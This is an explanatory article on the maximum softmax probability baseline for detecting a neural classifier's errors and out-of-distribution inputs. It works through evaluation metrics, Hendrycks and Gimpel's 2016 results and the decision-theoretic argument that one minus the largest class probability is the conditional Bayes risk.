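# The maximum softmax probability baseline for detecting misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs, and its Bayes-optimal justification

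## The classifier, its probabilities and the two detection tasks

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs by the object they show or film reviews by whether they are positive or negative. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which usually output a label and one number per class. These numbers are positive and sum to one, so they can be treated as probabilities. The largest is called the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. People who run classifiers use it as a measure of confidence, accepting the label when the MSP is close to one and discarding the input or passing it to a human when the MSP is low. Because the network already computes the MSP, using it requires no extra computation, and researchers treat it as the baseline against which they compare more elaborate confidence scores.

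The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is used to detect both misclassified inputs and out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those the network was trained on. Decision theory supports the first use. If the softmax outputs equal the true class probabilities, one minus the MSP is the lowest error probability any classifier can have on that input. There is no such argument for out-of-distribution inputs, although the MSP often detects them too.

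### Logits and the softmax

Suppose a network sorts daytime road photographs into three classes: car, truck and bus. Its last layer computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any real number. With K classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

$$\hat p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose a photograph $x$ has logits (2, 1, 0) for car, truck and bus. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.107, gives probabilities of about (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). The network predicts "car", the class with the largest probability. The MSP is 0.665, and the uncertainty score, 1−MSP, is 0.335.

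Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor. Logits of (12, 11, 10) therefore give the same probabilities as the example's (2, 1, 0), and the MSP depends only on the gaps between logits. Widening those gaps can raise it sharply. Doubling the example's logits to (4, 2, 0) lifts the MSP from 0.665 to 0.867. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which introduced the MSP as a baseline for both detection tasks, attributes the frequent overconfidence of softmax outputs to the steep growth of the exponential.

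### Why cross-entropy training aims at the true probabilities

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the cross-entropy on correctly labelled examples. The cross-entropy is the average of $-\log \hat p_y(x)$ over these examples, where $y$ is the true class. For the photograph above, the loss is 0.41 if it shows a car, 1.41 if it shows a truck and 2.41 if it shows a bus. The loss depends only on the probability of the true class, and the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that it is not obvious from a single example why this should favour accurate probabilities.

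The reason appears on averaging. Some photographs are ambiguous, say a distant vehicle in haze. Write $\eta(x)$ for the class posterior, the true probabilities of the classes given the input $x$, and suppose that for this hazy view they are 0.7 for car, 0.2 for truck and 0.1 for bus. The network has to give one output $q$ for the view, whatever the vehicle turns out to be, so its expected loss there is

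$$L(q) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k \log q_k .$$

This is lowest when $q = \eta$. The proof needs only the fact that $\log t \le t - 1$, with equality at $t = 1$ alone:

$$L(\eta) - L(q) = \sum_k \eta_k \log\frac{q_k}{\eta_k} \;\le\; \sum_k \eta_k\left(\frac{q_k}{\eta_k} - 1\right) = \sum_k q_k - \sum_k \eta_k = 0 .$$

Reporting the true probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) gives an average loss of 0.802. The nearby output (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) gives 0.808, and the overconfident (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) gives 1.396, because its loss is so large in the 30% of cases where the vehicle is not a car. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) derives the result from the same inequality, known as Gibbs's inequality. Statisticians call a loss like this one, whose expected value is lowest only at the true probabilities, a strictly proper scoring rule.

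This guarantee does not extend to trained networks. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) states that the true posterior minimises the expected loss over all predictors. A real network can represent only some of these predictors, and it trains on a finite sample in which most inputs occur once, with a single label rather than class frequencies. Its output usually can't be compared directly with the true posterior either, because, as Ferrer and Ramos point out, the true posterior is never available outside simulations. Cross-entropy therefore gives $\hat p(x)$ the right target, but how close a trained network gets to it is an empirical question.

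### Misclassified inputs and out-of-distribution inputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel considered two detection tasks for a trained classifier. Misclassification detection, which many authors call failure prediction, means predicting whether the classifier will get a particular test input wrong. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means determining whether the input comes from a different distribution than the training data. An error depends on both the input and the classifier, so a better classifier may get the same input right. Whether an input is OOD depends only on the training distribution and where the input came from.

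Inputs can depart from the training distribution through covariate shift, in which inputs look different but the classes stay the same, or semantic shift, in which a class absent from training appears. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car whose vision system learned to recognise cars by day. Seeing cars at night is a covariate shift, and meeting a bicycle is a semantic shift if bicycles were not among the system's classes. Benchmarks try to isolate each kind of shift. For ImageNet, a large photograph collection, Wang and colleagues test covariate shift with noisy, blurred or weather-damaged copies and with artistic renditions of the familiar objects. They test semantic shift with photographs of classes outside the standard thousand.

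The difference determines whether an input has a correct label. A night photograph of a car does, and the network may well predict it. If the only classes are car, truck and bus, a bicycle has no correct label, but the softmax probabilities for those three classes still sum to one.

Being OOD and being misclassified are therefore separate properties. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A network's accuracy fell from 93.7% at brightness factor 1 to 80.4% at factor 2, 55.2% at factor 3 and 37.9% at factor 4. At factor 2 the images are arguably OOD, yet the network still labels four in five of them correctly. At factor 1 they are ordinary test images, and it mislabels about one in sixteen. The only combination of shift and correctness that cannot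 occur is a correctly labelled input from a new class, since a cat-versus-dog classifier, for example, has no correct label to give a frog.

A perfect OOD detector would therefore accept the in-distribution mistakes and reject the brightened images that the network handles well. Guérin and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants safe predictions should test detectors on errors directly. They also object that nobody can say at which brightness an image becomes OOD, and definitions of OOD do vary in practice. The survey by Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describes the task for multi-class classifiers as detecting semantically different inputs, for which the model should give no prediction. The "full-spectrum" benchmark in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) goes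 further and counts covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution, so flagging the night-time car would be a false alarm there but a correct detection under a benchmark that treats every shift as OOD.

A deployed classifier faces both kinds of input, but researchers still mostly study the two tasks separately, as Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) note in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*.

### From a score to a detector

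A detector that uses 1−MSP as its score flags every input that scores above a chosen threshold. Some papers use the negative of the MSP instead, as *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) does for photographs of plant diseases. This puts the inputs in the same order, so it gives the same detector once the threshold is adjusted to match. Lowering the threshold catches more of the inputs that should be flagged (the positives) but also raises more false alarms among the others (the negatives). Most measures of detection evaluate the ordering as a whole, without a chosen threshold.

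Six photographs are enough to calculate the measures by hand. Their MSPs are invented, except for E's, which comes from the example with logits (2, 1, 0).

| Photograph | Network's label | MSP | 1−MSP | Label correct? | OOD? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: bus by day | bus | 0.98 | 0.02 | yes | no |
| B: truck by day | truck | 0.91 | 0.09 | yes | no |
| C: truck by day | bus | 0.84 | 0.16 | no | no |
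| D: car at night | car | 0.72 | 0.28 | yes | yes |
| E: car by day | car | 0.665 | 0.335 | yes | no |
| F: bicycle by day | car | 0.41 | 0.59 | no | yes |

**AUROC.** The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of positives a detector flags against the share of negatives it flags, at every threshold. The area under it, AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly drawn positive scores above a randomly drawn negative, with ties counting half. A random ordering gives 50% on average and a perfect ordering gives 100%. For misclassification detection, the positives are the errors, C and F, and the negatives are A, B, D and E. F scores above all four negatives, and C scores above A and B but below D and E. The positive therefore scores higher in six of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 75%.

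For OOD detection, the positives are D and F. The score again ranks F correctly in all four of its pairs, and it ranks D correctly in three, all but the pair with E, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 87.5%. A good result on one task need not carry over to the other, even with the same score and photographs, because the two tasks define the positives differently.

**Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR).** Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are positive, and recall is the share of positives that the detector flags. When the inputs are ranked from highest to lowest 1−MSP, the two errors are first (F, precision 1) and fourth (C, precision 2/4). Averaging the precision at each positive, a common way to compute the area, gives 0.75.

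Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on how common positives are. If each of the four correctly labelled photographs appeared ten times, every pairwise comparison would come out the same and AUROC would stay at 75%. But the detector would have to go through twenty-two inputs to find both errors, and AUPR would fall to about 0.55. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give an example with a single threshold. A detector that flags 60% of positives and 40% of negatives has a precision of 0.6 on ten positives and ten negatives, but 0.33 on five positives and fifteen negatives.

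A detector that scores at random has an AUPR equal to the share of positives, so an AUPR is hard to interpret without knowing that share. AUPR also depends on which class is treated as positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 network was wrong on 5% of its test images, so random scores give an AUPR of about 5% when errors are the positives and about 95% when correct classifications are. AUROC is the same whichever class is positive. Many researchers recommend AUPR when positives are rare, but *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) disputes this as a general rule.

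**Coverage, selective risk and AURC.** In selective classification the system may reject an input instead of labelling it. Coverage is the fraction of inputs it accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those. To trace the trade-off, sort $n$ test inputs from the most to the least confident, and let $\ell_j$ be 1 if the label of the $j$-th is wrong and 0 if it is right. Accepting the first $i$ gives a coverage of $i/n$ and a selective risk of

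$$R_i = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i} \ell_j .$$

If we accept the six photographs one at a time in the table's order, starting with A, the risks are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/3. The risk rises at half coverage, when we accept the confidently mislabelled truck C, then falls as we add the correctly labelled D and E. Accepting five photographs gives a lower risk than accepting three, which can happen only because the score ranks an error above correct answers.

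The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compute it as the average of the $R_i$, and Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, use the same formula for language models. The AURC for the six photographs is 0.186. Rejecting at random would give 0.333 in expectation, because the expected risk at every coverage would equal the overall error rate. A perfect ordering, with both errors ranked last, would give 0.089 rather than zero, because full coverage includes the errors. AURC therefore depends on both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of its ranking.

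Conventions for computing the area differ slightly. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points of the curve with straight lines and divides the area by the width of the coverage range, which starts at $1/n$ rather than zero. On the six photographs, this method gives 0.190 instead of 0.186. The gap shrinks as the test set grows, but on small test sets it can be as large as the reported differences between methods.

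## The maximum softmax probability baseline of 2016

Hendrycks and Gimpel posted their paper in October 2016 and published it the next year at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, had already tried thresholding a network's largest output to reject images of unknown classes. They found that it helped but was a "relatively weak tool", because it rejects uncertain predictions and only a small fraction of unknown inputs produce them. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the score on both misclassified and OOD inputs, across images, text and speech.

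### One score for two tasks

The procedure starts from a classifier trained in the usual way and changes nothing in it.

1. Run the classifier on test inputs that it did not see in training, and record the MSP of each.
2. For misclassification detection, split these inputs into the correctly and the incorrectly labelled, and compute AUROC and AUPR for telling the two groups apart by their MSPs.
3. For OOD detection, run the same classifier on inputs from another source, and compute the same measures for telling these from the original test inputs.

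No step fits anything to examples of errors or OOD inputs.

Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the in-distribution group of step 3 as the correctly classified test inputs when they set out the procedure, but as all test inputs when they describe the image experiments. Their figures fit the first description. A whole test set mixed with equally many noise images would make up 50% of the total, but they report 49% for CIFAR-10 and 43% for CIFAR-100, a harder dataset on which the network makes more mistakes. Excluding the misclassified images makes OOD detection look easier, since they tend to have low MSPs too. The CIFAR-100 network misclassifies 20.7% of its test images. If the MSP did not separate these from OOD images at all, including them would lower an AUROC of 91% to about 83%.

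### Results on errors

To classify images, Hendrycks and Gimpel used a small three-layer network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a wide residual network, a much deeper design, for each CIFAR dataset. For text, they trained classifiers to judge whether IMDB film reviews were positive or negative and to sort newsgroup posts and Reuters news stories by subject. They also trained networks to identify the part of speech of each word in *Wall Street Journal* articles and tweets.

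| Test data | Error rate | AUROC | AUPR for errors (chance level) | Mean MSP on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.69% | 97% | 48% (1.7%) | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96% | 93% | 43% (5%) | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 87% | 62% (21%) | 66% |
| IMDB reviews | 11.9% | 82% | 36% (12%) | 74% |
| Newsgroups, 15 subjects | 7.31% | 89% | 42% (7.3%) | 53% |
| Reuters, 6 subjects | 2.53% | 89% | 35% (2.5%) | 77% |
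| Reuters, 40 subjects | 7.55% | 91% | 45% (7.6%) | 62% |
| *Wall Street Journal* words | 3.68% | 96% | 51% (3.7%) | 71% |
| Tweets, words | 12.59% | 89% | 53% (13%) | 69% |

The score performs much better than chance in every case. On the image datasets, its AUROC falls as the classifier's error rate rises. The text results do not follow this pattern, because the IMDB classifier has both a lower error rate and a lower AUROC than the CIFAR-100 network.

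MNIST has the highest AUROC in the table, 97%, but its AUPR is only 48% because errors are so rare. Averaged over the errors, about half of the digits ranked at least as suspicious as a given error are classified correctly.

### Results on out-of-distribution inputs

For the image classifiers, the OOD inputs were photographs of scenes from the SUN dataset, characters from other alphabets (Omniglot), letters in various typefaces (notMNIST), and random noise. For text, Hendrycks and Gimpel used reviews from other sources, subjects left out of training, and words from tweets and weblogs.

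| Training data | OOD inputs | AUROC | Mean MSP on OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN scenes | 91% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88% | 77% |
| MNIST | Omniglot characters | 96% | 86% |
| MNIST | notMNIST letters | 85% | 92% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| IMDB reviews | product reviews | 95% | 62% |
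| Newsgroups, 15 subjects | the other 5 subjects | 75% | 65% |
| Reuters, 40 subjects | the other 12 subjects | 95% | 47% |
| *Wall Street Journal* words | tweets | 80% | 81% |
| *Wall Street Journal* words | weblogs | 61% | 93% |

The weblog result is the weakest. Hendrycks and Gimpel mark these examples as unusually close to the training distribution, since weblogs resemble newswire in style more than tweets do. The score reached 96% for detecting the same tagger's errors, so it can detect a classifier's mistakes very well and still barely detect a change of source. For the film review classifier, the score was better at detecting product reviews (95%) than errors (82%).

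The speech tests used a recurrent network that converts recordings into sequences of phones, the basic sounds of speech. Hendrycks and Gimpel did not test error detection here, because a transcription can be slightly or badly wrong. They made OOD inputs by mixing the recordings with eight kinds of background noise, from places such as airports, restaurants and trains. A human listener could still hear the speakers clearly, but the network's transcription error more than doubled. The AUROC was between 98% and 100% for each kind of noise. They also used recordings of Chinese speech as OOD inputs, and the AUROC for these was 85%.

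These results depended on Hendrycks and Gimpel removing the blank symbol's logit before computing the softmax, so that the MSP reflected the choice among actual phones. The network can output a blank when no new phone occurs, and it does so with high confidence at most time steps, whether or not the recording is noisy.

### Misleading as a probability, informative as a ranking

The MNIST network gives images of pure Gaussian noise an average MSP of 91%. These images contain no digit, so a user who read the MSP as the probability that the label is correct would be badly misled. An average this high also means that a threshold of 0.5 would accept at least four in five of the images.

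Yet the AUROC for the same noise is 90%. A randomly drawn, correctly labelled digit has a higher MSP than a randomly drawn noise image in nine pairs out of ten, because the MSPs of real digits are mostly even closer to one. Squaring every MSP would change the probabilities but not the AUROC, which depends only on their order. Hendrycks and Gimpel's central observation is that softmax probabilities have a "poor direct correspondence to confidence", but that correct predictions on familiar inputs still tend to have higher maximum probabilities than errors and OOD inputs do.

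Hendrycks and Gimpel also cite the high average MSP on errors, 86% for MNIST, as evidence that the probabilities are misleading, but this evidence is weaker than the noise result. Suppose a classifier gives every input an MSP of 0.9 and labels exactly 90% of them correctly. Its probabilities are accurate, yet its errors have an average MSP of 0.9 because every input does. Determining whether the MSP is too high requires comparing it with accuracy over all inputs.

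With $K$ classes, the MSP is also always at least $1/K$, because the probabilities sum to one. A two-class review classifier therefore has an MSP of at least 50%, even for a text that is not a review. In an appendix, Hendrycks and Gimpel try a confidence value without this lower bound, the logistic function of the largest logit, $c(x) = 1/(1+e^{-\max_k z_k})$. They score it by averaging $2c(x)-1$ over the inputs, with the sign flipped when the predicted label is wrong. It scores 97% on MNIST, 88% on CIFAR-10, 74% on tweets and 67% on IMDB. A constant confidence of 1 would score one minus twice the error rate, or about 97%, 89%, 73% and 73%. By this measure, the logistic value does no better than the constant on MNIST and does worse on CIFAR-10 and IMDB. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that a constant can score well when the classifier is accurate, so they add a second measure.

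How well MSP separates OOD inputs from in-distribution ones can vary a great deal between similar networks. In the first version of their paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel used narrower CIFAR networks than in the later version and trained them for 31 epochs instead of 50. On Gaussian noise, the first CIFAR-10 network had an average MSP of 98% and an AUROC of 84%, compared with 77% and 97% for the later network. For CIFAR-100 against SUN scenes, the AUROC rose from 80% to 91%. The AUROC for error detection hardly changed, staying at 93% on CIFAR-10 and rising from 86% to 87% on CIFAR-100. One pair of networks per dataset is not enough to tell which change was responsible, but a single OOD result clearly depends on the particular network as much as on the score.

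### A detector based on reconstruction

Hendrycks and Gimpel also built a detector, called an abnormality module, to show that the baseline could be beaten. It uses more of the network than the final probabilities. They train a classifier together with a decoder, extra layers that reconstruct the input from the classifier's internal representation. They then freeze both parts and train a few more layers to tell clean training examples from distorted ones, using the squared difference between the input and its reconstruction, among other signals. These layers output a score for how normal the input is.

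They tested the module on speech using a different network that identifies the phone in a single short frame of sound. The only noise in the training data was synthetic white, brown and pink noise, while the test recordings contained the realistic background noises. The AUROC averaged 97% for the module and 80% for the MSP across those recordings and the Chinese recordings. The gap was widest for car noise (98% against 70%) and restaurant noise (95% against 68%). On MNIST, the training distortions were blurring, rotation and added noise, and the AUROC averaged 100% for the module and 93% for the MSP across five kinds of OOD input.

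The MSP did much worse here than in the earlier speech test, where it had scored almost perfectly on the same kinds of noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute this to the noise having little effect on the second network's accuracy. The network's error rate was 29.69% on the ordinary test recordings and 30.43% on the distorted ones. A network that can still tell the phones apart about as well is unlikely to produce much lower MSPs. The module also uses the input's reconstruction, so it can detect a distortion that barely affects the classifier's accuracy. But someone who wanted only to avoid errors would gain little from rejecting these recordings.

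The module also has an advantage in this comparison because it trains on examples of distorted inputs, while the MSP requires none. Hendrycks and Gimpel report the module's results only for OOD detection, and describe it as better than the baseline on some tasks but not all.

A simpler alternative using the same softmax outputs is their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution, which measures how far the class probabilities are from being equal. In the first version of the paper, this score raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against Gaussian noise from 84% to 93%. The final version omits this result and reports only that the score's results were highly correlated with those of the maximum softmax probability.

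### How it became the standard comparison

Hendrycks and Gimpel advised later researchers to compute the MSP on their own classifiers and compare their detectors with that baseline, rather than with the exact numbers in the paper, since networks would improve.

*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) was an early paper to compare a new detector with the MSP, which Liang and colleagues call simply the baseline. Their method, ODIN, divides the logits by a large constant before the softmax and slightly alters each image to raise its MSP, which tends to rise more for in-distribution images. With each detector's threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 test images, the MSP also accepted 34.7% of a set of outside photographs, and ODIN accepted 4.3%. On CIFAR-100, with the same network design, the MSP's AUROC ranged from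 70% to 84% across seven OOD datasets, and ODIN's from 90% to almost 100%. Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on 1,000 held-out images from each OOD dataset, although they report that the choice of tuning images seems to matter little.

ODIN's final score is still a maximum softmax probability, computed after those changes. Outlier Exposure, as Salehi and colleagues describe it, trains the classifier on an additional set of outliers and then also thresholds the MSP. Papers from 2026 still use the unmodified score for comparison. *VOLTA* calls it the "simplest and most widely used baseline" for OOD detection. *DriveOSS* includes 1−MSP in a benchmark for finding unfamiliar objects in driving scenes, and *When to Trust a PFN* uses the MSP with models that make predictions from tables of data.

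### Softmax response, and the missing justification

Researchers working on selective classification arrived at the same score separately. Geifman and El-Yaniv call it softmax response in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They write that it had been part of neural network "folklore" for years, and credit papers from 1995 and 2000 with using it to reject inputs. They do not cite Hendrycks and Gimpel.

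Geifman and El-Yaniv wanted to guarantee a chosen error rate among accepted inputs. Their algorithm sorts a labelled sample by the score and searches for a threshold. At each candidate threshold, it counts the errors among the accepted examples and computes an upper bound on the true error rate that allows for random variation in the sample. On CIFAR-10, with a target of 1% and a guarantee meant to hold with probability 99.9%, the resulting classifier accepted 78.6% of fresh test images and mislabelled 0.92% of those. The guarantee comes from the labelled sample, so it does not require the MSP to be an accurate probability, though a poor ranking would make the system reject more inputs.

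They also compared softmax response with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly on each image with random units switched off and measures how much the output for the top class varies. The two methods performed almost identically on the CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet at 60% coverage, softmax response had an error rate of 10%, compared with more than 20% for dropout.

Neither paper explains why the largest probability should be the right quantity to threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel offer no decision-theoretic argument and rely on the score having worked on every kind of data they tried. They do not relate it to the lowest achievable error probability, assign a loss to rejection, or cite C. K. Chow, who had worked on optimal rejection in the 1950s. Geifman and El-Yaniv cite Chow's 1957 paper, but only as an early work on rejection. They write that they are "not familiar with a rigorous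 explanation" for softmax response, and offer an intuition from MNIST instead. In the layer before the output, the neurons that respond to the digit 8 are more active on average when the network labels an 8 correctly than when it mistakes another digit for an 8.

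## Why one minus the largest class probability is the conditional Bayes risk

Decision theory provides the missing explanation for softmax response in a few lines, if the true class probabilities η(x) are available. A trained network has only its estimate p̂(x), so the result applies to the MSP only to the extent that this estimate is calibrated.

### The best label and its error probability

Suppose a classifier must give the input $x$ a single label. Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for the right one. If the label is class $k$, the expected loss at $x$ is

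$$R(k \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \eta_j(x)\,\mathbf{1}[j \neq k] = \sum_{j \neq k} \eta_j(x) = 1 - \eta_k(x).$$

The last step holds because the probabilities sum to one. The risk $1-\eta_k(x)$ is smallest for the class with the largest $\eta_k(x)$, so

$$\min_k R(k \mid x) = 1 - \max_k \eta_k(x).$$

This minimum is the conditional Bayes risk. For the hazy vehicle with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the label "car" is wrong 30% of the time, "truck" 80% and "bus" 90%. No classifier that sees only this view can do better than 30%. Choosing the label at random doesn't help, because the risk is then a weighted average of these three error rates. For example, guessing each class with its true probability would be wrong 46% of the time.

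The classifier that picks the most probable class at every input is the Bayes classifier. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, already treated this rule as well known and wrote its error probability at $x$ as one minus the largest posterior probability. Averaging over inputs gives the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve:

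$$R^* = \mathbb{E}_X\!\left[1 - \max_k \eta_k(X)\right].$$

Suppose 80% of road photographs are clear, with probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for the three classes in some order. Another 15% are as hazy as the one above, and in the remaining 5% the vehicle is so distant that the probabilities are (0.4, 0.35, 0.25). The Bayes error is then 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.091.

The conditional Bayes risk is irreducible only for a given kind of input. Xu and Raginsky (2020) prove in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* that, for any loss, extra information about an input can lower the average Bayes risk but never raise it. Suppose a second camera divides the hazy views into two groups. In two thirds of them the probabilities become (0.95, 0.03, 0.02), and in the other third (0.20, 0.54, 0.26). The average probabilities are still (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), but the best label is "car" in the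 first group and "truck" in the second. The average risk falls from 0.30 to about 0.19, even though the risk in the second group is 0.46.

### The error probability of a trained network

A trained network does not always pick the most probable class. If its label is $\hat y$, the probability that it is wrong at $x$ is

$$1 - \eta_{\hat y}(x) = \underbrace{1 - \max_k \eta_k(x)}_{\text{conditional Bayes risk}} + \underbrace{\max_k \eta_k(x) - \eta_{\hat y}(x)}_{\text{excess risk}}.$$

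If the network labels the hazy vehicle "truck", its error probability of 0.8 is the sum of a Bayes risk of 0.3 and an excess risk of 0.5. The excess risk averaged over inputs is the gap between the network's error rate and the Bayes error.

Researchers often use the first part to measure aleatoric uncertainty, which is ambiguity in the data itself, and the second to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from imperfect knowledge of the class probabilities. More training data can reduce only the second. Xu and Raginsky derive upper bounds on the smallest excess risk that any learning method can achieve from $n$ examples when the data come from a model with $d$ unknown parameters. These bounds shrink in proportion to $d/n$ or $\sqrt{d/n}$, depending on the loss.

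A detector of a network's errors should rank inputs by $1-\eta_{\hat y}(x)$, the probability that the predicted label is wrong. This equals the conditional Bayes risk only where the network picks the most probable class (or one tied for it). Suppose a network labels two photographs "car", and the true class probabilities, with "car" listed first, are (0.55, 0.45, 0) for the first photograph and (0.1, 0.9, 0) for the second. The conditional Bayes risks are 0.45 and 0.1, but the network's error probabilities are 0.45 and 0.9. Ranking by the exact conditional Bayes risk would therefore flag the first photograph before the second, even though the network is more likely to be wrong about the second.

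The network's 1−MSP estimates both the conditional Bayes risk, $1-\max_k p_k(x)$, and the probability that the network's label is wrong, $1-p_{\hat y}(x)$. Because the network predicts the class with the largest output, the two estimates, $1-\max_k \hat p_k(x)$ and $1-\hat p_{\hat y}(x)$, are the same number. The true quantities differ only where the network ranks a less probable class above the most probable one, and there 1−MSP cannot equal both.

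### Other losses lead to other scores

Nothing in the derivation requires zero-one loss until the first line. For any loss $\ell(a, y)$, where $a$ is the classifier's output and $y$ the true class, the conditional Bayes risk is

$$H_\ell(\eta) = \min_a \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k\,\ell(a, k).$$

Cross-entropy training minimizes the average log loss, $-\log q_y$. The expected log loss is lowest at $q=\eta$, where it equals the entropy, $-\sum_k \eta_k \log \eta_k$. For the hazy vehicle, the entropy is 0.802.

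The Brier loss is the squared distance between the output and a vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Expanding the square gives

$$\sum_k q_k^2 - 2\sum_k q_k\eta_k + 1 = \sum_k (q_k-\eta_k)^2 + 1 - \sum_k \eta_k^2 .$$

The minimum is again at $q=\eta$, and its value is $1-\sum_k\eta_k^2$. This is also the probability of error when guessing each class $k$ with probability $\eta_k$, so it is 0.46 for the hazy vehicle.

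These scores can order inputs differently. Compare an input with class probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) with one at (0.6, 0.2, 0.2):

| Loss | Conditional Bayes risk | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | $1-\max_k\eta_k$ | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| Log | $-\sum_k\eta_k\log\eta_k$ | 0.693 | 0.950 |
| Brier | $1-\sum_k\eta_k^2$ | 0.500 | 0.560 |

The first input is riskier under zero-one loss, because the best label is wrong half the time. The second is riskier under the other two losses, because they also depend on how the remaining probability is divided, and the second input spreads it over two classes. The appropriate ranking depends on how the system is used. Zero-one loss fits a system that outputs one label when all mistakes are equally serious, while one of the other two fits a system that is judged on its full probability forecast.

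Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* that all three scores rank inputs in the same order when there are only two classes, because each score rises with the probability of the less likely class. They expect only small differences on datasets such as CIFAR-10, where the uncertainty on most images involves only a few classes.

Unequal error costs change the order even with two classes. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, consider decisions such as whether to treat a patient for a disease. Suppose a missed disease costs 0.9 and an unnecessary treatment costs 0.1. If the patient has the disease with probability $\eta$, withholding treatment costs $0.9\eta$ on average and treating costs $0.1(1-\eta)$, so the conditional Bayes risk is

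$$\min\{0.9\,\eta,\; 0.1\,(1-\eta)\}.$$

The lowest achievable expected loss is highest at $\eta=0.1$, where treating and not treating both have an expected loss of 0.09. At $\eta=0.5$ the doctor should treat, with an expected loss of 0.05. Under zero-one loss, however, the risk is highest for the patient at 0.5 and fairly low for the patient at 0.1. Schneider and colleagues note that measuring a model by its accuracy amounts to assuming that both kinds of error are equally bad, which they consider unrealistic for many decisions.

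Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) conclude in *ECUASn* that designers should derive an uncertainty score from the loss its users will face. A score derived from a different loss can lead to worse decisions about which answers to accept. Hofman and colleagues prove a related result for selective classification. For any loss, a system minimises the expected area under the risk-coverage curve by accepting inputs in order of increasing expected loss, provided the ordering and the curve use the same loss.

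They tested this with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, on a dataset of forest cover types. For each of zero-one, log and Brier loss, they drew the curve three times, ordering the test cases by the score derived from a different loss each time. The score derived from the loss being measured always worked best, most noticeably for zero-one loss. Misclassification detection counts all errors equally, as zero-one loss does, so this result favours one minus the largest probability over the entropy.

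### A bound on the error from the entropy

Although entropy can order inputs differently, it does limit the error probability. Hellman and Raviv were looking for bounds on the Bayes error that are easier to calculate than the error itself. With the entropy measured in bits (base-2 logarithms), their proof shows that for any number of classes

$$1 - \max_k \eta_k \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, H(\eta), \qquad H(\eta) = -\sum_k \eta_k \log_2 \eta_k .$$

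Averaging both sides over inputs shows that the Bayes error is at most half the equivocation, which is the average entropy of the class given the input.

For two classes, both sides of the inequality are functions of the smaller probability. Both equal 0 when that probability is 0, and 1/2 when it is 1/2. Between these points, the left side is a straight line and the right side is a concave curve, so the curve lies above the line.

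For more classes, the proof proceeds by induction. Let $a$ be the largest probability and $b$ any other, and merge their classes into one with probability $a+b$. The merged distribution has one class fewer and $a+b$ is its largest probability, so by assumption

$$1-(a+b) \le \tfrac12 H(\text{merged}).$$

Separating the two classes again adds $(a+b)\,h$ to the entropy, where $h$ is the entropy of a two-class distribution with probabilities $a/(a+b)$ and $b/(a+b)$. The two-class result gives $b/(a+b) \le \tfrac12 h$, so $b \le \tfrac12 (a+b)h$. Adding this to the inequality above gives $1-a \le \tfrac12 H(\eta)$, which completes the proof.

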